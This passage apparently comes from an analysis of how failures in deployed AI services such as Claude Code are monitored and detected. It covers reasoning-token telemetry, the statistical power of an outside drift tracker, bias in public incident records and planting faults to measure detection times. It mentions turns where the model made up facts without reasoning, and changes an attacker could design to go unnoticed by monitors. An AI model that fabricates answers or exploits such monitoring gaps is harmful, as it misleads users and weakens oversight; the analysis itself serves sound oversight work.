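The analysis attributed the decline to shallower reasoning. It estimated that Claude's reasoning was already about 67% shorter by late February, before Anthropic began hiding the reasoning from users in March, and noted that the hiding coincided with the drop in quality. bcherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. Anthropic's later report confirms that Claude reasoned less by default from March 4, but none of the three changes it lists would explain shorter reasoning in February.

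In another discussion, bcherny examined five conversations from a user who had complained. The telemetry correctly showed the high effort setting on every request, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version. A monitor that recorded only the setting would have missed this, but counting reasoning tokens on each turn might have flagged those answers. Skipping reasoning may usually be harmless for simple requests, but five conversations chosen because of a complaint can't show how often it is.

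### How long an outside tracker takes

The independent tracker in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and records the share it solves. Because it tests the same product customers use, it can detect changes to the product's instructions or settings as well as to the model.

| Tasks | Roughly | Smallest significant change in the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
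| 50 | One day | ±13.8% |
| 350 | One week | ±4.8% |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | ±2.3% |

If the instruction to write less had lowered the pass rate by 3 points, the tracker would have needed two to three weeks of results for an even chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. In that time, the tracker would have run 200 tasks, enough to detect a change of about 7 points. Comparing each day's results with the baseline at the 5% significance level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year if there were no real change.

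Running more tasks would help but cost more. A provider can also test before release and compare two versions on the same tasks, which removes much of the chance variation. An outside tracker can test only what the provider is serving that day.

Field data on security alerts are even scarcer. Naveed and colleagues found that few evaluations of monitoring tools take place in live production. Anthropic tested an activation probe on real traffic but could not count missed attacks because the traffic had no labels.

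### Failures that never reach the record

Public incidents are a biased sample because somebody had to notice each one. Programmers notice bad code, and ChatGPT's users noticed absurd flattery. If an attacker made the bank's fraud model approve 300 more fraudulent payments a day, the cardholders would complain to the bank about fraud without knowing that the model had changed. A list of known incidents therefore exaggerates how often users detect failures, and it provides little evidence about changes designed to go unnoticed.

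Known detection times are biased for the same reason. The average includes only faults that someone has found, so it leaves out a fault that has been running unnoticed for a year.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic wrote that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail" about its infrastructure. OpenAI had not announced its GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later Copilot flaw that could also have disclosed information. Microsoft had already fixed it and customers had nothing to do. The company says it published the notice only for transparency, so a less open company could have fixed the same flaw without disclosing it.

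Even an accurate report can make an incident look small or large, depending on which figure it uses. A September 9 notice, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, said the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The later postmortem added that about 30% of Claude Code users had sent at least one message to the wrong kind of server. Both can be true because, even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of hitting a wrong server at least once.

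After an incident, it is easy to find a metric that seems to have predicted it. Suppose a company tracks 200 unrelated metrics, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. On the day an incident begins, there is an 87% chance that at least one metric raises a false alarm. An investigator who later finds that alert may conclude that the metric predicted the incident. To judge the metric fairly, the investigator also has to count its alerts on days without incidents.

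A company can't rerun an incident with a different monitor, but it can replay some of the evidence. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic gave its automatic code reviewer the changes that had introduced the deletion bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is better evidence than a guess about what might have helped, but Anthropic already knew which changes to test, and it doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

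A provider could learn more by planting faults. For example, it might send 0.8% of its test traffic to a misconfigured server without telling the monitoring team, and measure how long the team takes to notice. If the team caught 20 planted faults out of 20, its true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be above 86%. The result would not apply to kinds of faults that nobody had thought to plant.
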